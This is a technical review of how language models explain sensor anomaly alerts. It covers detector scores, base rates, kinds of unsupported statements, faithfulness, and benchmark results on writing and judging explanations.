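# Keeping language-model explanations of sensor anomalies tied to the measured data

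## From sensor readings to a written diagnosis

An anomaly detector is a program that monitors measurements from a machine and raises an alert when they depart from normal behaviour. The alert contains only a time, a score and perhaps the name of a sensor. A large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to write, can expand this into a paragraph that tells an engineer which readings changed, suggests a possible fault and names something to inspect. Developers have used language models to explain alerts from detectors in oil wells, industrial control systems and maintenance software.

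A language model can describe a trend that no sensor recorded, or a fault for which nobody has evidence, as fluently as a real one. An explanation stays tied to the data when a reader can trace each statement about the readings back to a measurement. Whether a reader can do this depends largely on how the readings are processed before the model writes the explanation.

### Readings and anomalies

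A pressure gauge that reports once a second produces a time series, a sequence of values ordered by time. *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Zhong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lays out such data as a table with one row per timestamp and one column, or channel, per sensor. A series is univariate if it has one channel and multivariate if it has several. Real tables have gaps, and the interval between rows sometimes varies.

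Anomalies come in a few common shapes. *ARFBench* (2026), a set of test questions about software incidents, defines a transient spike as a sudden jump that soon returns to the normal range without anyone intervening. A level shift is a large, lasting change in the mean. In a change of variance, the readings scatter more or less widely than before, though their average may not change. Trends and seasonal cycles can change too. A level shift is easy to miss when you check readings one at a time because, as *A Typology of Data Anomalies* (2021) points out, no individual point in it is anomalous. For example, a pressure of 5.2 bar may be ordinary on its own, but it is abnormal for a gauge to show 5.0 for a month and then 5.2 every day since Tuesday.

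Some anomalies appear only in the relationship between two signals, which stop moving together while each stays within its usual range. *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes an industrial case in which one signal went flat and its correlation with a neighbour disappeared. An engineer who knew the system could conclude that the sensor had broken, and nothing in the flat signal indicated a fault in the machine.

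It is hard to tell from public data how often a broken relation between channels is the only sign of trouble. In *Anomalies in Multivariate Time Series Benchmarks Are Mostly Univariate*, Pinet, Cumin and colleagues (2026) compared the correlations between channels during each of 373 labelled anomalies, from eight widely used datasets, with the correlations just before it. With their default settings, they found no anomaly in which a relation broke while every single channel stayed normal. They conclude that the datasets are unfit for testing methods that model relations between channels. An explanation system tested only on these datasets has therefore hardly ever had to explain an alert whose only evidence was a lost correlation.

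The shape of an anomaly does not identify its cause either. *A Comprehensive Survey of Deep Transfer Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2023) lists temporary sensor error, machine malfunction, human error and ambient temperature among the possible causes, and several of these can produce the same spike.

### Scores, thresholds and the size of a change

The simplest detectors are statistical and flag any reading more than, say, three standard deviations from the mean. Others learn what normal operation looks like. In the reconstruction approach that Zhong and colleagues describe, a neural network compresses a window of readings into a short code and then rebuilds the window from it. Because the network was trained on normal data, it rebuilds normal windows well and abnormal ones badly. The anomaly score is the average squared difference between the real and rebuilt readings. A forecasting detector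 predicts the next readings and scores their difference from the real ones in the same way. Either detector raises an alert when its score crosses a threshold.

A score of 0.82 against a threshold of 0.60 means that the alert fired with some margin. The score is not a probability, so it does not mean that a fault is 82% likely. Zhong and colleagues also warn that fixed thresholds degrade quickly when operating conditions change, because the whole distribution of scores shifts too.

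A score says nothing about which sensor changed or by how much, so a separate calculation has to supply that. It compares two stretches of data: the baseline window, which holds the readings before the suspected onset, and the event window, which holds the readings during the event. Lopes, Vieira and colleagues (2026), in *An Explainable LLM Agent Layer for Open-World Anomaly Detection in Oil Wells*, compute three quantities for each sensor:

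$$\delta = \bar{e} - \bar{b}, \qquad \text{percentage change} = \frac{\delta}{|\bar{b}|} \times 100, \qquad z = \frac{|\delta|}{\sigma_b}$$

Here $\bar{b}$ and $\bar{e}$ are the means of the baseline and event windows, and $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation of the baseline. The first quantity is the mean change in the sensor's own units. The z-score expresses that change in multiples of the sensor's normal scatter. It is unsigned in this version, so the direction of the change has to come from $\delta$. Lopes and colleagues set a tiny minimum value for $\sigma_b$, since a constant baseline would otherwise cause a division by zero.

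The pump in the following table and all its numbers are invented. Its detector has raised an alert with an anomaly score of 0.82, above the threshold of 0.60.

| Sensor | Baseline mean | Baseline standard deviation | Event mean | Mean change | Percentage change | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing temperature | 61.0 °C | 1.5 °C | 67.0 °C | +6.0 °C | +9.8% | 4.0 |
| Vibration | 2.1 mm/s | 0.2 mm/s | 2.2 mm/s | +0.1 mm/s | +4.8% | 0.5 |

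The temperature change is about twice as large as the vibration change by percentage, but eight times as large by z-score. Percentages are also misleading for temperature because they depend on the scale's zero point. The same 6.0 °C rise is 9.8% in Celsius, 7.6% in Fahrenheit and 1.8% in kelvin, but its z-score is 4.0 on all three scales.

Turning a z-score into a word requires another rule. Lopes and colleagues call a change small when z is below 1, moderate when it is below 3 and large otherwise, and they call a sensor stable unless its mean has moved by more than half a baseline standard deviation. By these rules, the bearing temperature shows a large increase and the vibration is stable, because its mean moved by 0.1 mm/s, exactly half the baseline standard deviation of 0.2 mm/s. With a limit of 0.4 standard deviations, the vibration would be described as increased. These cut-offs are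 conventions, so whether an explanation is right to call a sensor "stable" depends on the cut-off used.

A z-score that compares means can also miss a brief spike. Suppose an event window holds 60 readings, one of which is ten standard deviations above the baseline mean while the rest average out to the baseline mean. The window's mean rises by only a sixth of a standard deviation, so the z-score is 0.17. Pinet and colleagues instead use the largest deviation of any single reading in the window, which here gives 10. Because two programs can report such different z-scores for the same spike, the definition has to be reported with the score.

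### How often an alert is right

Two fractions describe a detector's record. With TP for real faults that it flagged, FP for false alarms and FN for faults that it missed,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

Precision is the share of alerts that are right, and recall is the share of real faults that the detector finds. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, or how common faults are. Suppose that one stretch of readings in a thousand contains a fault, and that a detector catches 95% of the faulty stretches and raises a false alarm on 1% of the healthy ones. Out of 100,000 stretches, 100 are faulty, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 healthy ones. Only 95 of the 1,094 alerts are right, so precision is under 9%.

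*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general form. Write $p$ for the base rate, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the false-positive rate, which is the share of healthy cases that the detector flags. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

As $p$ shrinks, precision goes to zero unless the false-positive rate shrinks too. Stefan Axelsson made this argument about computer intrusion detection in 2000, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that the field still has no clear idea how low the false-positive rate must be.

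The effect is hard to see in benchmarks because anomalies are common in them. Across the eight datasets that Pinet and colleagues tabulate, the share of anomalous timesteps ranges from about 1% to nearly 33%. In SWaT, a water-treatment dataset, it is 11.56%. At that base rate, the same detector from the example above would have a precision of about 93%. Published scores can also mislead because of point adjustment, a scoring practice that credits a detector with an entire anomalous segment once it flags a single moment of it. Zhong and colleagues advise against it because it can make even random scores look competitive.

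People tire of false alarms. In the interviews behind *How Industry Tackles Anomalies during Runtime* (2024), three participants said they had come to ignore the emails they received about potential anomalies. Raising the detection threshold reduces false alarms, but the naval engineering experiments in *From PREVENTion to REACTion* (2025) found that thresholds conservative enough to suppress them could also let real failures go undetected.

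When precision is low, most of the alerts that a language model is asked to explain come from machines with nothing wrong with them. The question "what fault caused this?" implies that there is a fault, which is false for ten out of eleven alerts at 9% precision.

### From the alert to the written explanation

*LLM Agents for Time-Series* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) separates detection, which determines whether and when something abnormal happened, from diagnosis, which covers why and where it happened and how to respond. Many systems place an evidence record between the two. Ordinary code computes this structured summary from the readings and the detector's output. It lists scores and thresholds, the change in each sensor, any rules the readings violated, and the times. The language model receives the record instead of the raw readings, partly because models misread long columns of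 numbers. It then writes the explanation, and some systems check the draft automatically before anyone sees it.

*Detect First, Explain Later* (2026) follows this order for industrial control systems. Its detector is a digital twin, a software counterpart of the plant that tracks which physical constraints the readings violate. The resulting record lists the violations under labels such as "Constraint_01", along with how persistent they are and which parts of the process they affect. The language model, GPT-5-mini, writes an interpretation only after this record is made, and it must cite the labels it relied on. An operator can look up the cited labels, but a label does not guarantee that the sentence next to it follows from the recorded violation.

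Operators want a written diagnosis because an alert leaves most of the work undone. *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), a design guide for a particle accelerator's controls, describes control-room staff responding to an alarm, judging from its frequency, timing and context whether something deeper is wrong, and passing the matter to technicians who interpret the data and diagnose the problem. *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (O'Donncha, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports practitioners' estimates that reviewing a single asset takes roughly 20 to 30 minutes of searching through maintenance records, sensor histories and analytics platforms. The paper's own system assembles the evidence and writes a summary in 15 to 30 seconds. The comparison somewhat favors the system, because the longer figure comes from conversations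 rather than timed reviews and the shorter one leaves out the time a person needs to check the result. Even so, most assets currently get no regular review.

Alerts can be made readable without a language model. *From Benchmarks to Production* (2026) describes a detector deployed in electricity production that works on explicit, named features of the signal. Operating staff reported that these features pointed them directly to physical causes. When a detector already produces such output, a written explanation adds less but can still be wrong in the same ways.

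### Five kinds of statement

Suppose a language model receives the invented pump's record (the table above with the score and the threshold) and writes a draft containing these five sentences.

| Sentence in the draft | Kind | What the record holds |
|---|---|---|
| "Mean bearing temperature rose from 61.0 to 67.0 °C." | Supported | Exactly these values |
| "Vibration rose sharply." | Contradicted | A change of 0.1 mm/s, z = 0.5 |
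| "Motor current climbed to 48 A." | Fabricated | No motor-current reading |
| "Vibration reached z = 4.0." | Misattributed | z = 4.0, for bearing temperature |
| "The lubrication failed." | Cause the record cannot establish | Nothing about oil or grease |

The temperature sentence is a grounded claim because the record supports it, including which sensor it concerns. The other four are hallucinations in the broad sense of statements that the supplied data contradict or do not support. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) divides such errors into intrinsic ones, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which add information the source does not contain. An extrinsic addition may be true. The pump's motor may have drawn 48 amperes, but the model was given no reading that showed it.

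"Vibration rose sharply" is harder to catch than an outright invention because it is partly true. The mean did rise, but "sharply" conflicts with a change of half a standard deviation, and a reviewer who checks only the direction will miss the error. A program that only looks for each number from the draft somewhere in the evidence will accept the misattributed sentence, because 4.0 does occur in the record. The check has to match the number together with its sensor and quantity.

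Unlike the other claims, "the lubrication failed" cannot be confirmed or ruled out by reading the table more closely. Poor lubrication heats bearings, but so do overload, misalignment and a warm pump room, and a faulty temperature probe can produce the same readings. Lubrication failure is worth mentioning as a diagnostic hypothesis, a proposed cause that someone should test, but the data do not support it as a finding.

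Models often take this last step. In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 14,922 explanations of unusual days in college students' phone and wearable data, written by three small models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-5-nano). The models usually described the anomaly correctly and kept events in the right order, but they then added causes, such as stress or fatigue, that the data could not establish. Zhu and colleagues argue that softer wording does not fix this, because "may suggest stress" still goes beyond a record that contains no evidence of stress. For the pump, "the lubrication may have failed" would be better supported if the record also included evidence about lubrication, such as an overdue greasing in the maintenance log.

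### Three ways of being right

An explanation can be wrong about why the alert fired, or about the pump, even if the data support every sentence. It can be faithful to the data, meaning that its statements match the readings; faithful to the detector's reasons, meaning that it names what pushed the score over the threshold; or true about the machine. "Faithfulness" causes confusion because different fields use it differently. Alansari and Luqman apply it to output that stays consistent with the input the model received. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction.

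Suppose the invented pump's detector had learned that bearing temperature and vibration normally rise together, and its score jumped because this time only the temperature rose. The explanation "the alert fired because the bearing temperature was four standard deviations high" would quote the data correctly but give the wrong reason for the alert. An operator who believed it might add a temperature limit and expect it to catch the next such event, but the limit would miss the event if only vibration rose.

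Suppose instead that a software bug multiplied the vibration readings by ten on their way into the detector. "The detector responded to a jump in vibration" would then accurately explain the score, but it would mislead anyone who took it to describe the recorded values, and the pump might be working perfectly. An explanation can also be right by luck. If a mechanic opens the housing and finds dry bearings, "the lubrication failed" was true, even though neither the record nor the detector supported it. And if the temperature probe had drifted, an explanation could quote every reading correctly and identify what triggered the detector, yet still describe heat that was never there.

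In the arrangement of detector, record and writer, the writer can describe the readings accurately without giving the detector's reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg note that when a separate component writes a textual account of another model's decision, nothing guarantees that the account is faithful to that decision. The same is largely true of a language model that sees only the pump's table. *LogSemFuse* (2026), which concerns anomalies in computer logs, makes the related practical point that prompting a language model directly does not ensure that its explanation rests on the evidence behind the detector's decision. The training data in *Peak-Detector* are an unusually clear case. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the correct positions of heartbeats in a signal and asked it to justify them. Such a justification can fit the signal perfectly, but it cannot be a record of how anyone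 found the beats.

Whether the detector's reasons matter depends on the reader's purpose. An engineer tuning the pump's detector needs to know what moved the score, while a mechanic repairing the pump mostly wants to know what the readings did and what is wrong with the pump. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) studied this question only for methods that divide credit for a prediction among its inputs. They compared credit-risk scoring with biological discovery and found that a different method suited each.

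Sounding right is different from all three kinds of correctness. Jacovi and Goldberg call how convincing an explanation is to people its "plausibility", and argue that human judgments of an explanation's quality measure only that. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that persuasive but unfaithful explanations can conceal a model's failures, such as reliance on a spurious correlation. High ratings from engineers who have read only the text are therefore weak evidence that an explanation is correct in any of the three senses.

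Each sense needs its own test. Comparing the explanation with the evidence record shows whether it is faithful to the data, provided that the record is correct. Testing faithfulness to the detector requires access to the detector. One can remove the temperature channel and see whether the score falls below 0.60, or use a detector that reports each sensor's share of the score, as *M²AD* (2025) does. Finding out whether the explanation is true of the machine takes an inspection, which often comes late. *M²AD* tested its system on equipment data from Amazon's fulfilment centres, but the data had no exact labels for real anomalies. Its stricter rule therefore counted an alert as correct if a maintenance work order followed between one and seven days later. A work order shows that somebody found a reason to send a mechanic, but that reason may differ from the one in the explanation.

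## What goes wrong when a model reads raw sensor values

The invented pump's evidence record fits in two rows of a table, but it is based on far more readings. A temperature probe that reports once a second produces 3,600 values an hour. A developer could paste them all into a prompt and ask the model what is wrong, instead of writing code to summarise them.

Early results of this approach were poor. In *Large language models can be zero-shot anomaly detectors for time series?* (2024), Alnegheimish, Nguyen and colleagues gave 492 series with known anomalies to GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B and asked for the anomalous values. GPT-3.5 reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.133, and Mistral-7B reached 0.223. About four in five of the alarms were false. When asked for positions instead of values, GPT-3.5 often listed positions beyond the end of the series. Mistral-7B's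 score rose to 0.525 when it only had to forecast the next readings and ordinary code compared the forecasts with the data. The best conventional detector reached 0.753.

Researchers have suggested several reasons for such failures. A model may misjudge the size of a number that the tokenizer has split into pieces, lose track of its position in a long table, or fail to calculate a statistic over hundreds of values. It may also default to a fault explanation that is common in its training text. Only some of these explanations have been tested in experiments.

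Many of the experiments come from Zhou and Yu's *Can LLMs Understand Time Series Anomalies?* (2024). They noticed that papers on forecasting often explained the behaviour of language models without testing the explanation, so they turned seven of these explanations into hypotheses. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash, Qwen-VL-Chat and InternVL2-Llama3-76B, which all accept images as well as text. Each synthetic dataset held 400 series of 1,000 readings, and the models had to give the start and end of every anomaly. The main score was affinity F1, which gives partial credit for an interval near a real anomaly.

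| Hypothesis | Test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning does not help | Prompts with and without reasoning | Kept |
| Models find cycles because they tend to repeat tokens | Slight noise, so that numbers stop repeating exactly | Rejected |
| Skill at arithmetic explains skill with trends | A prompt that teaches a wrong way to add | Rejected |
| Images work better than text | The same series as a plot and as numbers | Kept |
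| Models share the blind spots of human vision | Accelerations too slight for people to see | Rejected |
| Shorter inputs work better | 1,000 readings cut to 300 | Kept |
| All model families behave alike | Comparison of the four models | Rejected |

### Numbers cut into tokens

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each one with an identification number. In an example from Alnegheimish and colleagues, the GPT tokenizer cuts 234595678 into 234, 595 and 678, and the model receives 11727, 22754 and 17458. These identifiers don't encode the size of the numbers, so the model has to learn from training text that 234 is smaller than 595. A token's value can also depend on the length of the number it appears in. If a tokenizer takes three digits at a time from the left, 9876 and 98765 both begin with the token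 987, which is worth 9,870 in the first number and 98,700 in the second.

If models misread numbers because their tokenizers group digits together, putting spaces between the digits should help, since each digit then gets its own token. In the trials by Alnegheimish and colleagues, spaces helped GPT-3.5 but not Mistral-7B, whose tokenizer already separates digits, as the explanation predicts. Zhou and Yu found a weaker effect, with spaces improving only GPT-4o-mini, and only on the dataset of changed trends.

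Even that gain may have little to do with how well the model reads numbers. On shortened trend series, GPT-4o-mini's affinity F1 rose from 11.8 to 26.2 out of 100 with spaced digits. Its ordinary precision, recall and F1 were all exactly 22.75, which corresponds to 91 of the 400 series. Most likely, the model correctly answered "no anomaly" for 91 series and found no anomalies in the rest. Spaces also make the input longer, which causes other problems.

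The spacing experiments support only a small effect of tokenization that depends on the model, but two papers make larger claims that are plausible. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026) suggests that tokenization may destroy the meaning of a motion-sensor feature such as a mean acceleration of 0.2801. If so, replacing raw readings with summary statistics would not solve the problem, since a mean is tokenized too. *Large language models in medical time series analysis* (2026) more broadly traces many hallucinations to the gap between continuous signals and language.

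### Long tables

To tell an operator when the bearing began to heat up, a model must find the right reading and identify its row. A plain list of values has no row numbers, so the model has to count. GPT-3.5 produced positions beyond the end of the series, which look like counting errors.

Zhou and Yu tested the effect of length directly by using interpolation to cut each series from 1,000 readings to 300. Scores rose consistently, even though the shortened series contained less information. Long inputs lowered GPT-4o-mini's scores less than those of the other models. Length has the most direct experimental support of the proposed causes, but the experiment does not show whether the models lost count, overlooked readings or failed in some other way.

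Evidence is mixed on whether writing the row number beside each value helps. Zhou and Yu tried it and found that no text format was consistently better than the others. *LLaTiSA* (2026) reports fewer numerical hallucinations when a model receives a plot and an image of a table of positions and values. That model was trained to read such tables, whereas the four that Zhou and Yu tested were general-purpose.

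A long table also uses up the space a model has for working. In *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?*, Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner (2026) limited how much models could write before answering. When gpt-oss-120b worked from the raw numbers alone, 26.8% of its answers on one benchmark hit the limit before they were complete, compared with 4.2% when it queried the data with code.

Real installations produce much more data than these tests used. In *Detect, Explain, Interpret*, Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues (2026) recorded 171 measurements a minute from a storage cluster for about 17 hours at a time, or about 175,000 readings per recording. They gave their models statistical features, plots or written descriptions instead of the raw values.

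### Statistics over hundreds of values

To say that a signal has become less steady, a model needs to compare something like the standard deviation before and after the change. Computing each standard deviation means averaging the readings, subtracting the average from every reading, squaring the differences, averaging the squares and taking the square root. With 250 readings on each side of the change, that takes 500 subtractions and 500 squarings. A program does this instantly, but a language model produces text one token at a time, so it must either write out the work at great length or arrive at the result without visible steps.

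Zhou and Yu tested whether language models use arithmetic to find anomalies. Their prompt taught the model to add without carrying the one, so that 678678 plus 123123 comes to 791791 instead of 801801. Gemini-1.5-Flash's accuracy on five-digit sums fell from 100% to 12%, but its reasoning on logic questions was unaffected. Anomaly detection scores hardly changed, and Zhou and Yu concluded that models do not find anomalies by arithmetic.

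The result does not show how models state quantities. People can see that a line on a chart has become jagged without calculating anything, but they cannot tell at a glance that its standard deviation rose from 3.2 to 7.1. An explanation for an operator needs both the observation and the number. There is some evidence that the calculation is an obstacle for models. In experiments by Rechtorík and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b answered 65.3% of questions correctly from raw values and 78.0% when it could also run code on them, though some of that gain may come from fewer unfinished answers.

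### Familiar fault stories

A language model learns to produce likely continuations of text. Maintenance manuals and forum posts often mention lubrication after "the bearing is running hot", so a model that has misread the sensor values, or never used them, can still write a fluent sentence about grease. This explanation fits many reported errors, but it is the hardest to check, because testing it requires knowing how the training text influences a particular answer.

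In *Do Time-Series QA Systems Read the Time Series?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested whether the answers of four time-series question-answering systems depend on the readings at all. The systems all used base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers kept each question the same and changed the data. Without any readings, three of the systems called every series normal and the fourth, ChatTS, called every series anomalous. Giving the same answer every time still scored 46% or 54%, depending on the answer.

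On questions about the pattern in a series, ChatTS was right 59.9% of the time with the readings and 59.2% without them. About 30% of its answers changed, so it did not simply ignore the data, but the changes to right answers and to wrong ones nearly cancelled out. Shuffling the readings raised its accuracy at detecting anomalies from 62.5% to 68.9%. Shuffling removes trends but keeps extreme values, so ChatTS was probably relying more on extreme values than on the order of the readings. Shuffling lowered the accuracy of another system, TimeOmni-VL, from 70.9% to 56.5%.

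These results show that a model can get much of an answer from the question and its answer choices. The storage-cluster experiments by Stanzione and colleagues come closer to testing a separate question, whether training text favours particular faults. Engineers deliberately disconnected disks, cut off servers or killed storage software, so the true cause of each fault was known. Models from the Claude, Gemini, Grok, Llama and Mistral families then had to detect anomalies and classify the faults. Most of them flagged every recording as anomalous, although 83 of the 215 were normal. They also tended to classify faults as disk failure. The best model, Claude, reached an average F1 of only 0.24 on the type of fault.

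Disk failure may well be the storage fault that people write about most. The preference appeared even though the models did not receive raw columns of numbers, so misreading sensor values cannot fully explain it. But the wording of the questions, or the way faults look in a plot, could produce the same preference. Comparing models whose training texts mention the faults in different proportions would distinguish between these explanations. Until then, it is reasonable to conjecture that frequent mentions of a fault in the training texts contribute to the preference. Telling the models that there was an anomaly and which components it affected raised their scores for identifying the type of fault by only 4.7 percentage points on average.

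### Plots and written reasoning

If columns of numbers are the problem, a plot of the same readings might avoid it. Zhou and Yu found that models scored higher with images than with text on every kind of anomaly, except for the two proprietary models on changes in frequency. The difference was largest on trends, where Gemini-1.5-Flash scored 5.3 with the numbers and 60.2 with the plot.

That comparison overstates the benefit of plots. In the trend dataset, 230 of the 400 series contained no anomaly, so a model that always answered "none" would score 57.5. GPT-4o-mini scored exactly 57.5 from the plots on every measure, so it almost certainly gave that answer each time. Gemini's score of 60.2 is barely higher. On this dataset, the plots mainly stopped the models from raising false alarms. On the datasets with odd points and out-of-range values, always answering "none" would score only about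 30, so the advantage of images there is easier to trust.

The same problem weakens another conclusion. Five people who looked for 20 very slight accelerations found none of them, but the models scored about as well on these as on ordinary trend changes. Zhou and Yu took this as evidence that models do not share human blind spots. But both datasets had 230 series without anomalies, so a model that always answered "none" would also get the same score on both.

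A newer model still did somewhat better from plots than from numbers. *Twice Upon a Time* (2026) tested the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on four sets of reasoning questions about time series. The model's average score was 0.563 from numbers, 0.610 from plots and 0.599 from both together. On one set, it scored higher from numbers than from plots, 0.730 to 0.675. The older GPT-4o had scored 0.540 from numbers, so GPT-5 improved little on raw text. Plots have a drawback for explanations, since it is hard to read an exact value such as 67.0 °C off a line. *LLaTiSA* pairs its plots with a table for that reason.

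Zhou and Yu also reported that asking models to reason step by step lowered their scores, but the detailed results are more mixed. When Gemini-1.5-Flash was given one solved example of a trend anomaly, written reasoning lowered its score on plots from 62.6 to 51.8 but raised its score on numbers from 13.7 to 21.2. Zhou and Yu compared the three best prompts with reasoning against the three best without. On trends, Gemini's three best prompts without reasoning all used plots, but at least one of the three with reasoning used numbers, because only two reasoning prompts used plots. Some of the gap on trends therefore comes from using numbers instead of plots, not from reasoning.

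Their finding no longer holds in general. *TimeOmni-o1* (2026) compares a model trained to reason about time series with a version that answers directly. The reasoning model scored higher in nine of 12 subject areas. On counting questions, it went through the events one by one, while the direct-answer version stated only a total. The direct-answer version often called a normal series anomalous, whereas the reasoning model first checked the defining features of each class. The models that Zhou and Yu prompted in 2024 had no comparable training.

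Longer written reasoning also contains more statements that can be wrong. Chen and colleagues extracted the individual claims from the written reasoning of two systems and had GPT-5.6 Sol check them against the readings. The data supported 49.4% of the claims by TimeOmni-1 and 50.1% of those by TimeOmni-VL. Under a stricter test of each answer as a whole, only 2.1% of TimeOmni-1's answers and 11.2% of TimeOmni-VL's rested on properly supported facts. One answer correctly reported amplitudes of 14 and 7.29 and then called the second one larger, though comparing them requires neither a long table nor a hard calculation.

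Stronger models that can run their own calculations do much better on some tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 86.0 in *TimeSage-EV* (2026), which tests agents on data that keeps changing, but large-scale evidence extraction was still a weak point.

### Writing an explanation and judging one

In most of these tests, the model had to give a position or choose among answers, but an operator receives a paragraph of several facts. *TSQueryBench* (Sivalingam, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) tests whole explanations. It uses 500 series of 100 to 500 readings each, with 50 series for each of ten question types. A program generated the series, so the correct statistics are known exactly.

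The program also used templates to generate three explanations for each series. The correct one used the true statistics. The partly correct one described the right event but changed its numbers by up to 15%. The incorrect one said there was no event, put it in the wrong place or named the wrong pattern. For example, in a series with a spike at step 35, the correct explanation gave a rise of 451.51%, the partly correct one gave 470.4%, and the incorrect one said there was no significant anomaly.

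Six models each wrote their own explanation, picked the best of the three explanations, and labelled single explanations as correct, partly correct or incorrect. They also listed all the anomalies in a separate set of 100 series, each containing one to ten anomalies.

| Model | Wrote a correct explanation | Picked the best of three | Labelled a single explanation correctly | Counted the anomalies exactly | F1 for locating anomalies |
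|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.53 |

Each of the six models wrote a fully correct explanation less than 40% of the time on average, but the rates differed greatly between question types. The next table gives the lowest and highest share of correct written explanations among the models, along with the facts in the program's own correct explanation.

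| Type of question | Facts in the correct explanation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spike on a linear trend | Position, percentage change, z-score | 0.46 | 0.98 |
| Mean shift | Mean of each half, percentage difference | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| Shape | Name of the shape, turning point, start and end values | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| Trend comparison | Slope of each half, which is steeper | 0.00 | 0.70 |
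| Structural break | Position, mean before and after, percentage shift | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| Largest spike | Position and size | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Order of segments | Correct order, mean of each segment | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Drop in a seasonal cycle | Position, percentage change, z-score | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Several measures at once | Position, percentage change, z-score, variance before and after | 0.00 | 0.18 |
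| Change of variance | Position, standard deviation before and after | 0.00 | 0.04 |

Gemma 4 was right about 98% of the spikes and none of the mean shifts. A spike stands out, and two neighbouring readings are enough to describe it. In the example above, the value jumps from 16.17 to 89.20, and one division gives the percentage. Describing a mean shift requires two averages over dozens or hundreds of readings. We would expect this pattern if models struggle with statistics over many values.

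The format of the answers, as well as the calculation, may explain the low scores. Qwen 3 8B, one of the smallest models, was right on 88% of the mean shifts, while no other model exceeded 8%. Sivalingam and colleagues attribute this difference to answer format. Models that used the structure required by the grading rules did far better. Some of the zeros may therefore come from answers that identified the shift but did not report both means.

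Similarly, every model scored close to zero on changes of variance. In one series, the standard deviation fell from about 7.17 to 3.25 around step 45. Qwen 3 8B wrote that the swings became smaller after step 34, citing four individual readings but no standard deviations. The annotator marked the explanation incorrect, not partly correct, although the direction of the change was right. The explanation does fail, because it would give an operator the wrong time and no measure of the change, but the near-zero scores do not mean that the models detected no difference.

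The models were better at finding events than at counting them. In a series with nine anomalies, Qwen 3 8B found all nine but also reported two that did not exist. When the series length increased from 100 to 500 readings, Gemma 4's F1 for locating anomalies fell from 0.99 to 0.63, while Qwen's rose from 0.50 to 0.58.

Sivalingam and colleagues conclude that models judge explanations much more reliably than they write them. If that is right, a developer could let one model write and another check. But the raw scores exaggerate the difference. A judge that picks one of three explanations at random is right a third of the time, whereas a model has almost no chance of writing a correct explanation by luck. The same holds for the three labels, which occur equally often. To put the scores on a fairer footing, one can rescale a judge's accuracy $a$ so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect record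 gives 1:

$$a' = \frac{a - \tfrac{1}{3}}{1 - \tfrac{1}{3}}$$

For single explanations, rescaling lowers Qwen's score from 0.72 to 0.58 and Gemma 4's from 0.67 to 0.51, both still well above those models' scores for writing. DeepSeek's score falls from 0.56 to 0.34, only slightly above its 0.30 for writing, and Gemma 3's falls from 0.47 to 0.21, compared with 0.13 for writing. Claude 3 Haiku's falls to 0.03. It scored 0.33 on four of the ten types, which is what a judge would get by giving every explanation the same label. LLaMA 3.1 scored 0.29 before rescaling, which is worse than such a judge. The conclusion therefore holds clearly for Qwen and Gemma 4, weakly for DeepSeek and Gemma 3, and not for Claude 3 Haiku or LLaMA 3.1.

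On spikes, four of the six models did worse at picking the correct explanation than at writing one, which also contradicts the claim that ranking beats writing on every type of question. Gemma 4 scored 0.98 at writing and 0.50 at picking, and DeepSeek scored 0.94 and 0.54. On changes of variance, Claude 3 Haiku picked the right explanation 18 times out of 50, when guessing would give about 17.

Judges may have earned some of their high scores without using the sensor readings. The program changed each number in the partly correct explanations separately, so the numbers can contradict each other. One of these explanations gave the increase in the mean from 8.66 to 21.37 as 109.69%, but it is 147%. A judge could reject that explanation by checking the arithmetic, without the sensor data. The program also made the incorrect explanations wordier and more hedged. A judge that rejected those for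 their style and then guessed among the rest would pick the correct explanation half the time.

Gemma 4's results weakly suggest this kind of shortcut. It picked the correct explanation 50% of the time for spikes, where the numbers in an explanation are not arithmetically related, and 94% of the time for structural breaks, where they are. But Qwen 3 8B reached 96% on both spikes and trend comparisons, so such shortcuts cannot explain every good score. Still, explanations that a language model writes for real alerts will not come from these templates, and their errors may be harder to spot.

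The scores for writing explanations come from a single annotator, who graded all six models. Every series is synthetic and has a cleaner pattern than a pump or a storage cluster would produce. Four of the models have between 8 and 31 billion parameters, and Claude 3 Haiku dates from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. Even Qwen 3 8B, the best judge in the test, got 28% of the labels wrong.

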